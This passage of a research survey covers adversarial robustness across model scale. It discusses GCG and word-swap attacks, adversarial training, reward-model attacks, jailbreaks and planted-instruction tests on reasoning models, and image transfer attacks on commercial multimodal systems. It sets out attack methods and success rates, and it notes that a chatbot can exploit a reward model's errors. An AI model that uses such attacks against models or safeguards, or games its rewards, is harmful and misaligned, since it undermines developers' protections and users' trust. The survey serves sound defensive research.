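While success is rare, the attack success rate $\rho$ approximately follows a power law in the attacker's compute $\kappa$, $\rho \approx 10^{b}\kappa^{a}$. If $a$ were 1, doubling the compute would double a success rate of 1% to about 2%. The slope $a$ was usually a little smaller for larger models, so extra compute helped the attacker less against them. But in some cases, including BEAST on spam, larger models had steeper slopes.

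Larger Pythia models needed more rounds of attack to reach a given success rate, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. Attacking a larger model always takes more compute, because each round runs the model. The extra compute gives the owner of a large model some protection, but it would be needed even if the large model relied on non-robust features just as much as the small one.

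The seventh task used the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and measured whether an added string could make them answer harmful questions they had previously refused. Attack success fell steadily as model size increased. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models probably learned more from it, so the result does not show the effect of size alone.

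### Larger models need fewer attacked examples but more compute

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained the classifiers. In each round, they attacked 200 new texts with GCG and added the attacked texts to a pool. They then trained each classifier on 1,000 texts, drawn partly from this pool and partly from the original data. They made the attack stronger from round to round because it would otherwise soon have stopped finding errors.

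Five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. For Pythia on spam, an attack that used a millionth of a model's pretraining compute on each email succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The training used about ten times as much compute as an attack on one email, but it protected the model on all of them.

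Larger Pythia models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, mostly because they were more robust to begin with. Attack success fell at about the same rate in models of all sizes, so their lead stayed about the same. The largest model still needed more compute overall than the smallest. It has about 1,500 times as many parameters, so attacking it and updating its weights each take about 1,500 times as much compute per token, but it needed nowhere near 1,500 times fewer examples.

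To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales the points lie close to a line, which means that the attacker's compute $A$ depends on the defender's compute $D$ roughly as

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where $s$ is the slope and $c$ is a constant for each model size. With a slope of 1, a defender who doubles their compute forces the attacker to double theirs. For every model size tested, the slope was below 1. Suppose it is 0.5. When the defender doubles their compute, the attacker needs only $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4 times, as much as before. If the attacker doubles their compute too, they now have 1.4 times what they need, and their success rate rises above 2%.

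Attacks can still take a lot of compute when the slope is below 1, because the attacker needs compute for every text, while the defender trains the model only once. The compute needed for an attack also depends on the constant $c$, which grew with model size, so larger models were harder to attack after the same amount of compute had gone into defence. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could have the advantage in the long run if they keep increasing both model size and adversarial training. They are extrapolating from models that are small by current standards, and part of the extra compute the attacker needs is just the compute required to run a larger model.

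Accuracy on unaltered text stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, whereas robust image models usually lose accuracy on unaltered images. The difference probably comes from the form of the attack. PGD can erase faint patterns anywhere in a photograph, but an attack string leaves the original email intact. The classifier can keep using every clue in the email, including fragile ones, if it learns to ignore the string.

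Tests with other attacks support this reading. The table shows how well adversarial training carried over to attacks that the models had not seen.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end of the text | The same attack with twice as many rounds | Yes, at all sizes |
| GCG at the end of the text | BEAST, a weaker attack | Yes, at all sizes |
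| Random strings | GCG | Partly for small models, much less for large ones |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG string 90% of the way through the text | Mostly for large models, less for small ones |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG string at the start of the text | Not reliably at any size |

The models seem to have learned to discount odd text near the end of the input. If adversarial training had removed their sensitivity to meaningless strings, the position of the string should not matter much. What the larger models learned was somewhat broader and also worked when some genuine text followed the string. The smallest Qwen2.5 model could not handle even this small change in position on the harder task of judging harmlessness, although it could on spam.

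### Swapping words instead of adding strings

Word substitution resembles image attacks more closely, because it alters the original text and is supposed to preserve its meaning. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the gradient to find the most influential words and replaced them with similar words that increased the model's loss. They tested three model families, Google's T5 and Meta's OPT and Llama, after fine-tuning each model on the task. The table gives attack success rates for some of the sizes. The two middle tasks are judging the tone of short film comments and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

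| Model | Film reviews | Short film comments | Same meaning | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million | 84.9% | 73.0% | 95.9% | 58.1% |
| T5, 770 million | 83.1% | 94.0% | 77.7% | 29.0% |
| T5, 11 billion | 66.0% | 76.7% | 92.0% | 15.3% |
| OPT, 125 million | 23.0% | 15.9% | 21.8% | 25.9% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 18.6% | 12.9% | 15.5% | 28.3% |
| OPT, 13 billion | 15.0% | 18.5% | 11.6% | 18.1% |
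| Llama, 7 billion | 13.5% | 15.3% | 11.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama, 13 billion | 13.0% | 15.7% | 11.9% | 17.7% |

T5 became much more robust with size on news topics. The attack success rate listed for the largest T5 model is 15.3%, although its listed accuracies imply about 8%. Either figure is the lowest for any T5 model on that task. On short film comments, the largest T5 model was slightly easier to attack than the smallest, and the 770-million-parameter model was much easier. OPT became more robust with size on film reviews and sentence meaning. On short film comments, it improved up to 6.7 billion parameters, where attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time, and then got worse at 13 billion.

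Model family mattered more than size. On film reviews, the attack succeeded 23% of the time against the smallest OPT model and 66% of the time against a T5 model 88 times as large. This may be partly because the attack works differently on the two designs. It replaced about 13% of the words for the large T5 model and 4% for the small OPT model, which suggests it found fewer useful replacements for OPT.

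The attack measured the similarity of two words by how close they are in the model's internal representation, which is an imperfect guide to meaning. Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so their representations can be close together. Some successful attacks on film reviews may therefore have changed the opinion in the review. Replacing a single word is less likely to change the topic of a news article, so the news results are probably the most reliable, and they show a fairly clear benefit of size.

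### Reward models at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Its errors matter even without a human attacker, because a chatbot trained for high scores will tend to find whatever the reward model wrongly prefers. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2 in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. These reward models are based on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and learned from 26 million pairs of better and worse answers. As far as Tamber and colleagues know, the reward models had no adversarial training.

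Robustness did not rise steadily with size, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to attack. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer raised its score more often as the models grew. This shows that a reward model can become better at ranking answers while becoming easier to influence with irrelevant text. The inserted sentences were readable, so the result is not direct evidence about meaningless patterns.

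Tamber and colleagues also trained their own reward model with 3 billion parameters and defended it in several ways. For the first three attacks in this table, the attacker edits a bad answer until it scores higher than a good one.

| Adversarial training | Typos and moved words | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
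| On typos and moved words | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| On all of these and on PGD | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

As in the experiments of Howe and colleagues, robustness to one form of attack carried over only partly to others. Training on gradient-guided swaps, which produce nonsense, gave hardly any protection against inserted sentences. No defence did much against plausible word swaps, where another language model proposes replacements that fit the context. Training again reduced ordinary performance only a little, with the combined defence lowering average accuracy at choosing the better answer from 63.3% to 62.9%.

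The attackers had a large budget of up to 512 steps, with 256 candidate texts at each step. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller budgets made defences look much better than they were, but so many edits can change what an answer means. In one of their examples, the edited answer to an unsafe request warned against it, and a person might also prefer that to the original. The high success rates in the first three columns therefore include some reasonable changes of judgment as well as real errors.

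### Chat models: strings and persuasion

Several comparisons find that optimised strings work less well on larger chat models. One of them, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), suggests that the search has more trouble finding good strings in larger models. If so, the strings may still exist, and a better search would find them. The paper also reports that checking how the answer begins, a common shortcut for scoring attacks, greatly overestimates success compared with having another model judge the whole answer.

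A similar doubt applies to strings that an attacker optimises on one model and uses on another. *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades* (2024) describes a string, optimised on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, that raised the marks language models gave to essays. It tended to raise marks less when the grader was the larger of a pair of models, such as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters rather than 70 billion. But the larger models also differ more from the 8-billion-parameter model, so they might be just as vulnerable to a string optimised on them. Making such a string would have taken more compute than was available.

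Size seems to protect chat models less from readable jailbreaks than from GCG. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much an attacker achieves per unit of compute against Qwen2.5 chat models. From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, this fell by a factor of 19.7 for GCG but only 2.6 for a set of readable jailbreaks. Most of the fall for GCG could be due to the 7-billion-parameter model taking about 14 times as much compute to run, rather than to greater robustness.

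*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven chat models on jailbreaks such as role-play and disguised requests. Larger models were less vulnerable on average, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but with only seven models, a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, 30.8% against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and 18.4% against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. How a developer trained the model evidently matters more than a two- or threefold difference in size.

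Protections added around a model can also matter more than its size. In the same tests, a short reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly cut attack success from 50% to 10% for Mistral and from 45% to 5% for Llama 3.1. These figures come from only 20 prompts per model, and nobody measured whether the reminder also made the models refuse harmless requests. Howe and colleagues point out that the companies behind leading models probably also use separate models to screen inputs and outputs. When a new product is harder to jailbreak than the last one, the improvement may therefore come from the screening. Testing with the screening switched off is needed to show whether the model itself has changed.

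### More reasoning at the time of the attack

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing more makes OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They saw this as an alternative to scaling up pretraining, which had brought little or no robustness. They cite an earlier finding that models with more pretraining compute were less robust on jailbreak tests.

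In the simplest experiments, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. One attack filled the space with many examples of the wrong behaviour. For any given number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The rate sometimes rose first, because even a misled model needs some reasoning to work out the right answer and multiply it by seven.

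The models had no adversarial training for these tasks. Zaremba and colleagues argue that longer reasoning helps a model apply its rules to an unfamiliar input. Attack success also fell when the models read web pages with planted instructions, reaching zero in most settings.

o1-preview was also harder for people to attack when it reasoned longer. Forty testers tried to make it break its content rules without knowing how much it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between were all about the same. Prompts that had worked at another level worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

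More reasoning did not help when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker rewrote harmful requests until the model answered, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Often it removed the harmful purpose, leaving a request for general information that the model's rules may well have allowed. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute these successes more to how the attacks were scored than to a failure of the model.

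Zaremba and colleagues' most informative test for non-robust features was an attack with "soft tokens". A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and in this attack the attacker used the gradient to choose those numbers directly. Because this white-box attack can use inputs that correspond to no real text, it is the closest equivalent in language to PGD on an image. With enough soft tokens of unlimited size, the attack succeeded nearly every time, and some of the tokens grew to more than 1,000 times normal size. When soft tokens were limited to normal size, longer reasoning helped the models resist, but the attack still worked well with enough of them. Reasoning evidently made the models' sensitivity to strange inputs harder to exploit but did not remove it.

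An attacker can also try to cut a model's reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this much more effectively on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for unusually short reasoning as a sign of this attack.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They forced each model to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. It also became better at keeping a secret in its instructions. However, extra reasoning made almost no difference on plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. The gains depended on a clear rule in the prompt, such as an order not to follow instructions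 in the data, which a model has more opportunity to apply when it reasons for longer.

The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that attackers could read the reasoning. They now counted a failure whenever the reasoning itself contained the forbidden material, whatever the final answer was. On planted instructions, the success of one model with 14 billion parameters fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. The mathematics is simple. If each token has a small chance $p$ of revealing something it should not, the chance of at least one such token among $L$ is

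$$1-(1-p)^{L}$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The harm depends on the attacker's aim. A secret that appears in the visible reasoning has leaked, but a planted instruction that the model mentions and then ignores may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem, because some models use tools while they reason and could take a harmful action before they answer.

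These later tests used fixed prompts rather than strings optimised against each model. Stronger attacks reduce the benefit of reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra compute at inference gave models that accept images as well as text little protection against gradient-based attacks unless adversarial training had already made them fairly robust. They suggest that a model must represent an attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it before more reasoning can help.

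## Can small image changes still mislead current multimodal systems?

In tests published in 2026, faint changes to photographs made systems as recent as OpenAI's GPT-6 describe things that were not in the picture. The success rate depends on how much the attacker may alter the image and on what counts as success. Attackers mostly failed when they wanted one particular wrong answer to a question, but succeeded more than 90% of the time against several systems when they only needed a description resembling some other picture.

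White-box attacks can cut the accuracy of open image encoders to almost zero, but they require a model's weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret for their leading models. Researchers therefore use transfer attacks. They choose a source photograph and an unrelated target image, and alter the source slightly until several open encoders give nearly the same output for both. Then they show the altered photograph to a commercial system and ask what is in it. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a picture of a butterfly, and many systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, described someone in bed with cats.

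### GPT-6 and other recent systems

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the newest systems in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They used four open CLIP encoders to make the altered images, with 100 pairs of source and target pictures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored how well each system's description matched the target, from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counted as a successful attack. That threshold is lenient, because on a similar scale published by Nie and colleagues, 0.3 to 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme but are not very alike.

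| System | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 76% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 95% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 97% | not tested |

GPT-6 Luna's result at 16/255 was 76% in the first run and 58% in a second, so small differences in the columns based on 100 pairs mean little. Zhao and colleagues did not test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 4.

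A stricter measure gives lower numbers. People had written a few keywords for each target picture, and the judge checked how many each description matched. At 16/255, GPT-6 Astra's descriptions matched at least half the keywords in 50% of cases and all of them in 20%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 88% and 48%.

Zhao and colleagues also asked people to identify the altered pictures in a set of 50 photographs, half of which were altered. At 16/255, people caught 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they caught 27% and wrongly flagged 7%. They knew some pictures were altered, so somebody scrolling past would presumably notice fewer. Still, people can sometimes see these changes, unlike the change to the panda image.

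### Other definitions of success

Nie and colleagues used 1,000 source images and three CLIP encoders, and they set a higher bar, requiring a similarity score above 0.5. They judged visibility by the size of the changes rather than by asking people. The table shows the six commercial systems they attacked at more than one perturbation budget.

| System | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 77% |
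| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 57% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 80% |

The altered images worsened answers to questions as well as captions. When Nie and colleagues asked these six systems ordinary questions about the pictures, average accuracy fell from 60.7% on clean images to 16.1% on altered ones, although nobody had designed the changes with those questions in mind.

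In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report attack success rates of up to 93% against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying those systems beforehand. They kept the peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which means a typical change of less than about 8 brightness steps out of 255. The 93% figure is the best case, so it is not a good guide to the average.

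In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested how much a basic attacker could achieve by running plain PGD, rather than a new technique, on open CLIP models, mostly at 8/255. In one test they altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing, to match the words "fake news", and asked each system five times whether the event was real. Gemini 3 Pro Image called the event fake every time, Grok 4.2 in 97.5% of answers, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick in 67.5%, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. The test used only eight photographs, but such answers could do harm if people trust a chatbot to check facts.

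In a larger test, with 90 altered portraits of ten public figures, hiding an identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. Four systems failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases. They named the attacker's chosen person in 54% (Grok 4.2), 49% (Qwen 3.6 Plus), 36% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 22% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). At 4/255, almost no attempts to make a system name a chosen person worked. Pictures with prominent text, such as a medicine box, needed 32/255, probably because the systems read text well.

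Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) report the lowest rates in *Fighting Fire with Fire*. They wanted to protect homework by making chatbots choose a particular wrong option. They altered the pictures in 300 multiple-choice questions, again at 16/255, and counted only questions that a system had answered correctly with the original picture. The table pools their three question sets.

| System | Questions | Chosen wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
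|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 247 | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 258 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 247 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 184 | 7.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 241 | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 5.9% | 0.4% |

On the school science questions, which a system can often answer from the text alone, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer in only about 2% of cases. The search for a harmful image change was also much shorter than in the other studies. But when Braun and colleagues repeated each successful question 30 times, the systems tended to keep giving the chosen wrong answer.

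### Are newer or larger systems harder to mislead?

Comparing an old system's result in one study with a new system's result in another would be misleading, because attacks also improve. Nie and colleagues compared two attacks using the same three open encoders and the same ten commercial systems. The average success rate was 36% for an attack from 2025 and 77% for their own.

Single studies show some sign of progress. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and 60% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. The 2025 attack's success rate fell further, from 98% to 40%. Different models judged the results for the two generations, which could explain part of the drop. But the share of descriptions that matched at least half of the keywords, a measure that leaves the judge less discretion, also fell, from 79% to 50%.

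Nie and colleagues' results suggest the same, but much more weakly. Their attack succeeded 88.3% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 83.2% against the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. It succeeded 88.4% of the time against an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and 80.5% against the larger Llama 4 Maverick. In both families the larger model was also from a newer generation, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and generation. The attack succeeded 71.4% of the time against Gemma 3, which has only 12 billion parameters, less often than against either of the large models.

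Braun and colleagues found no clear trend across model generations. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the chosen wrong answer slightly more often than GPT-5.4, and the two Gemini generations were about equal. These differences amount to a few questions.

The large drop from GPT-5 to GPT-6 doesn't show that GPT-6 is robust to white-box attacks. A transfer attack can fail because the system no longer relies on fragile patterns, or because it relies on different ones from CLIP. There is some evidence for the second explanation. When Zhao and colleagues added two open models with different training to the four CLIP encoders, success rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. An attack using the models' own weights would probably succeed more often still, but only OpenAI can run that test.

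### More reasoning does not correct the picture

Longer reasoning seems to do little to help models resist altered images, and may even make them more vulnerable, though it can help language models resist text attacks when their instructions are clear. Nie and colleagues attacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with altered images at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high, and found no consistent decline in the attack's success rate as effort increased. Against GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time when the model answered directly and 70% of the time at high effort. In one case, GPT-5.5 resisted the attack when it answered directly, but described the attacker's scene after high-effort reasoning about the same picture.

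That example shows that extra reasoning can turn a failed attack into a successful one, but not that it usually does. Nie and colleagues do not give the number of images in this test. With 100 images, a gap of six points could easily arise by chance. Zhao and colleagues found no clear trend on GPT-5, where attacks succeeded 100% of the time at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. The safer conclusion is that reasoning does not reliably protect against these attacks.

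This suggests that the error lies mostly in perception. If a system encoded the picture correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion, more time to reason should help it detect the mistake. But if the encoder has already passed on something resembling a bed with cats, the system will describe a bed with cats however carefully it reasons. Longer reasoning might also resolve a blurred mixture of two scenes into the wrong one, which would explain how it could increase errors, although nobody has tested this.

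Models can detect that an image has been altered and still be misled by it. Zhao and colleagues describe cases in which o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, zoomed in on a suspicious part of the picture, called it uncertain, and still gave an answer close to the target. When Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a portrait of a woman next to a copy altered to resemble a man, it described two people of different genders. When asked directly, Claude, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT could all identify the manipulated picture by its visible noise, but they did not connect it with the original.

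However, these changes do not completely erase the information in the original picture. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a news article so that systems misidentified its subject, but the systems still reported the headline correctly when the question directed attention to the article's text. So some of the right evidence reached the later stages, and the wording of the question affected whether they used it.

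### Why images made on one model work on another

None of these attacks needed the commercial system's weights. Most of the images were made with CLIP encoders far smaller than GPT-6, and Nie and colleagues needed only about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card. When they used a single CLIP encoder, their attack still succeeded 60% of the time on average against the six systems in the table above.

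The attack's success depends on the pattern of the changes as well as their size. Zhao and colleagues also ran an older, weaker attack at the same 16/255 budget. Its changes were nearly as large overall, but it succeeded at most 5% of the time on any of the six recent systems. To mislead the commercial system, a pattern that moves CLIP's output towards "marina" has to move that system's output in roughly the same direction, which requires the two models to respond to some of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts this for models that learned from similar pictures. It also predicts that a pattern that fools several differently trained models is more likely to fool another, as happened when Zhao and colleagues added the two extra open models.

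However, researchers have had little success in making image jailbreaks that transfer from one multimodal model to others. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks on a model's internal activations generally cannot.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a network first turns an input $x$ into internal activations $h(x)$, and then turns those into an answer $g(h(x))$. Build a second network that mixes the activations with an invertible matrix $A$ and undoes the mixing afterwards:

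$$\tilde h(x) = A\,h(x), \qquad \tilde g(z) = g(A^{-1}z)$$

The two networks produce the same output for every input. If an attacker changes the input by $\delta$, both outputs become $g(h(x+\delta))$, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a vector $v$ to the activations, the first network outputs $g(h(x)+v)$, but the second outputs $g(h(x)+A^{-1}v)$. If $A$ is a random rotation in thousands of dimensions, $A^{-1}v$ is almost at right angles to $v$, and an attack designed for the first network will probably not work on the second.

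Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real image classifiers and language models. Changes to the activations could fool the model they were designed for but failed on others. Image jailbreaks of multimodal models fall between attacks on inputs and attacks on activations. The attacker changes pixels, but the language model receives the picture as a list of vectors from a connecting layer, which each developer trains separately. Gupta and colleagues found that these attacks could transfer when two models arranged the vectors similarly enough.

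This may partly explain Braun and colleagues' low success rates. They chose each change to make whole open models, including their language parts, produce one particular letter, while the more successful attacks only had to change how the encoder represented the image. The argument shows that input attacks can transfer, but it doesn't fully explain why they do. The two networks in the example above compute the same function. GPT-6 and CLIP do not, so for attacks to transfer between them, they must still be sensitive to some of the same changes.

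### A common encoder, or a visible trace of the target?

Commercial systems may contain CLIP or a close relative. Transfer would then show that developers reuse parts, and would be weaker evidence of patterns that any model learns from photographs. The companies don't publish their encoders, so outsiders can't check directly, but one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments on older systems provides an indirect test. They made images at 16/255 on different pairs of open encoders. Patch size is the width of an encoder's square patches in pixels.

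| Open encoders used | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 models, patch size 14 | 91% | 81% | 5% |
| Two CLIP models, patch size 14 | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| Two CLIP models, patch size 16 | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| Two CLIP models, patch size 32 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

Unlike CLIP, DINOv2 was trained without captions, yet adversarial images made using it fooled GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost as often. A shared copy of CLIP can't easily explain that. The Claude 3.7 results give more support to the idea of a common encoder, because success there depended mainly on patch size, which is part of a model's design rather than a property of the photographs. Transfer evidently requires some similarity in how two models process an image, but not the same encoder or even the same kind of training.

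Results from open systems with known encoders support this. Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 95.5% of the time against LLaVA 1.6, which uses a CLIP encoder. It also succeeded 90.4% of the time against InternVL3.5, 88.3% against Qwen3-VL and 71.4% against Gemma 3, which use other encoders. Sharing an encoder helps the attacker, but the attack still succeeds most of the time without a shared one. All these encoders learned from large collections of photographs, many with captions, so similar data could still have taught them similar patterns.

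The altered pictures may also contain visible traces of the target, which is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on CLIP tend to leave visible marks even at 4/255 or 8/255, and suggest that these marks may partly explain why the attacks transfer. When they optimised random noise to match the words "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared, along with legible scraps of the words. They did not have to keep that image close to a photograph, so the trace could be far stronger than one within a normal budget. But Nie and colleagues also found outlines of the target when they amplified the changes in their altered photographs. In some answers, the systems mentioned both the original picture and the target. Gemini 3.1, for instance, described one altered picture as a duck superimposed on a toy-like structure.

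If the traces make the attack work, the systems may be giving far too much weight to faint versions of familiar shapes, rather than using patterns that are alien to people. Such a pattern could still be non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, but it would be perceptible.

The tests with people do not settle whether visible traces of the target explain the attack's success, because Zhao and colleagues asked only whether a picture had been changed. A better test would show people the altered photographs and ask them to pick the hidden target from a few options. If they did no better than chance on pictures that fool GPT-6, visible traces could not be the explanation. Images at 4/255 would be most useful, because their traces should be faintest. At that budget the attack still succeeded 57% of the time against Grok 4.7, but at most 20% of the time against Gemini 3.8 Flash and the GPT-6 models.

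## Does theory say that bigger models or more data should be more robust?

Theory only partly supports the idea that scale brings robustness. According to the best-known theorem, a model needs a great many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, but a model with that many can still be fragile. More data removes this fragility in some mathematical settings but not in others.

### The law of robustness

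The theorem concerns the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. For a function $f$, it is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. Suppose a classifier outputs a positive number for cats and a negative one for dogs, and gives +1 for a certain photograph. An attacker has to lower the output by 1 to change the answer, so the change to the photograph must have a length of at least $1/L$. A small constant therefore guarantees some robustness. A large constant proves much less, because it may come from one steep place in the input space that no real photograph is near.

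Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant. Their setting has $n$ training examples, each a list of $d$ numbers with a partly random label, and a model with $p$ parameters. Suppose the model's training error is below the noise level, which means that it has fitted some of the randomness in the labels. Then, with high probability,

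$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ omits constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on how far the error is below the noise level. Fitting the labels takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes roughly $nd$ when inputs are scaled to a typical length of 1.

The proof needs a property called isoperimetry. In high dimensions, the outputs of a smooth function on random inputs often cluster tightly around their average:

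$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

Here $c$ is a constant that depends on the data. Gaussian data satisfy this condition, as do points spread evenly over a sphere.

The rest is a counting argument. Suppose each label is +1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss, and pick one function with constant $L$. Its outputs cluster around a single value, which can't be close to both labels, so at least one of the labels is a rare output. The chance of producing that label at a random point is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, and the chance of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. If we round each parameter to a limited number of digits, a model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ functions, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this condition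 gives the law.

Two papers from 2026 show that the result does not depend much on the exact assumptions. The counting step needs a limit on the size of the parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke found that without one the law can fail for three-layer networks. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the law holds for two-layer networks with ReLU-type units and weights of any size, up to a logarithmic factor. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, obtained essentially the same rate for data that cluster less tightly, mixtures of different kinds of data, models with several outputs, and dependent training examples.

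### An ImageNet-sized example

The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so their product, $nd$, is about $1.9\times10^{11}$. For a model with a billion parameters, the law gives a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt{193}$, or about 14, ignoring constant factors.

The number of pixel values is probably the wrong $d$, however. Natural photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller "effective dimension". They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet but are not sure it fits their setting, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Their own guess is a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count. The choice changes the answer enormously:

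| Dimension $d$ | Parameters needed for a constant near 1 | Lower limit on $L$, 100 million parameters | Lower limit on $L$, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (every pixel value) | 193 billion | 44 | 14 |
| 1,500 (two orders of magnitude lower) | 1.9 billion | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 40 (the published estimate) | 51 million | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With the lowest dimension, many ordinary image models already have enough parameters, although white-box attacks still reduce their accuracy to almost zero.

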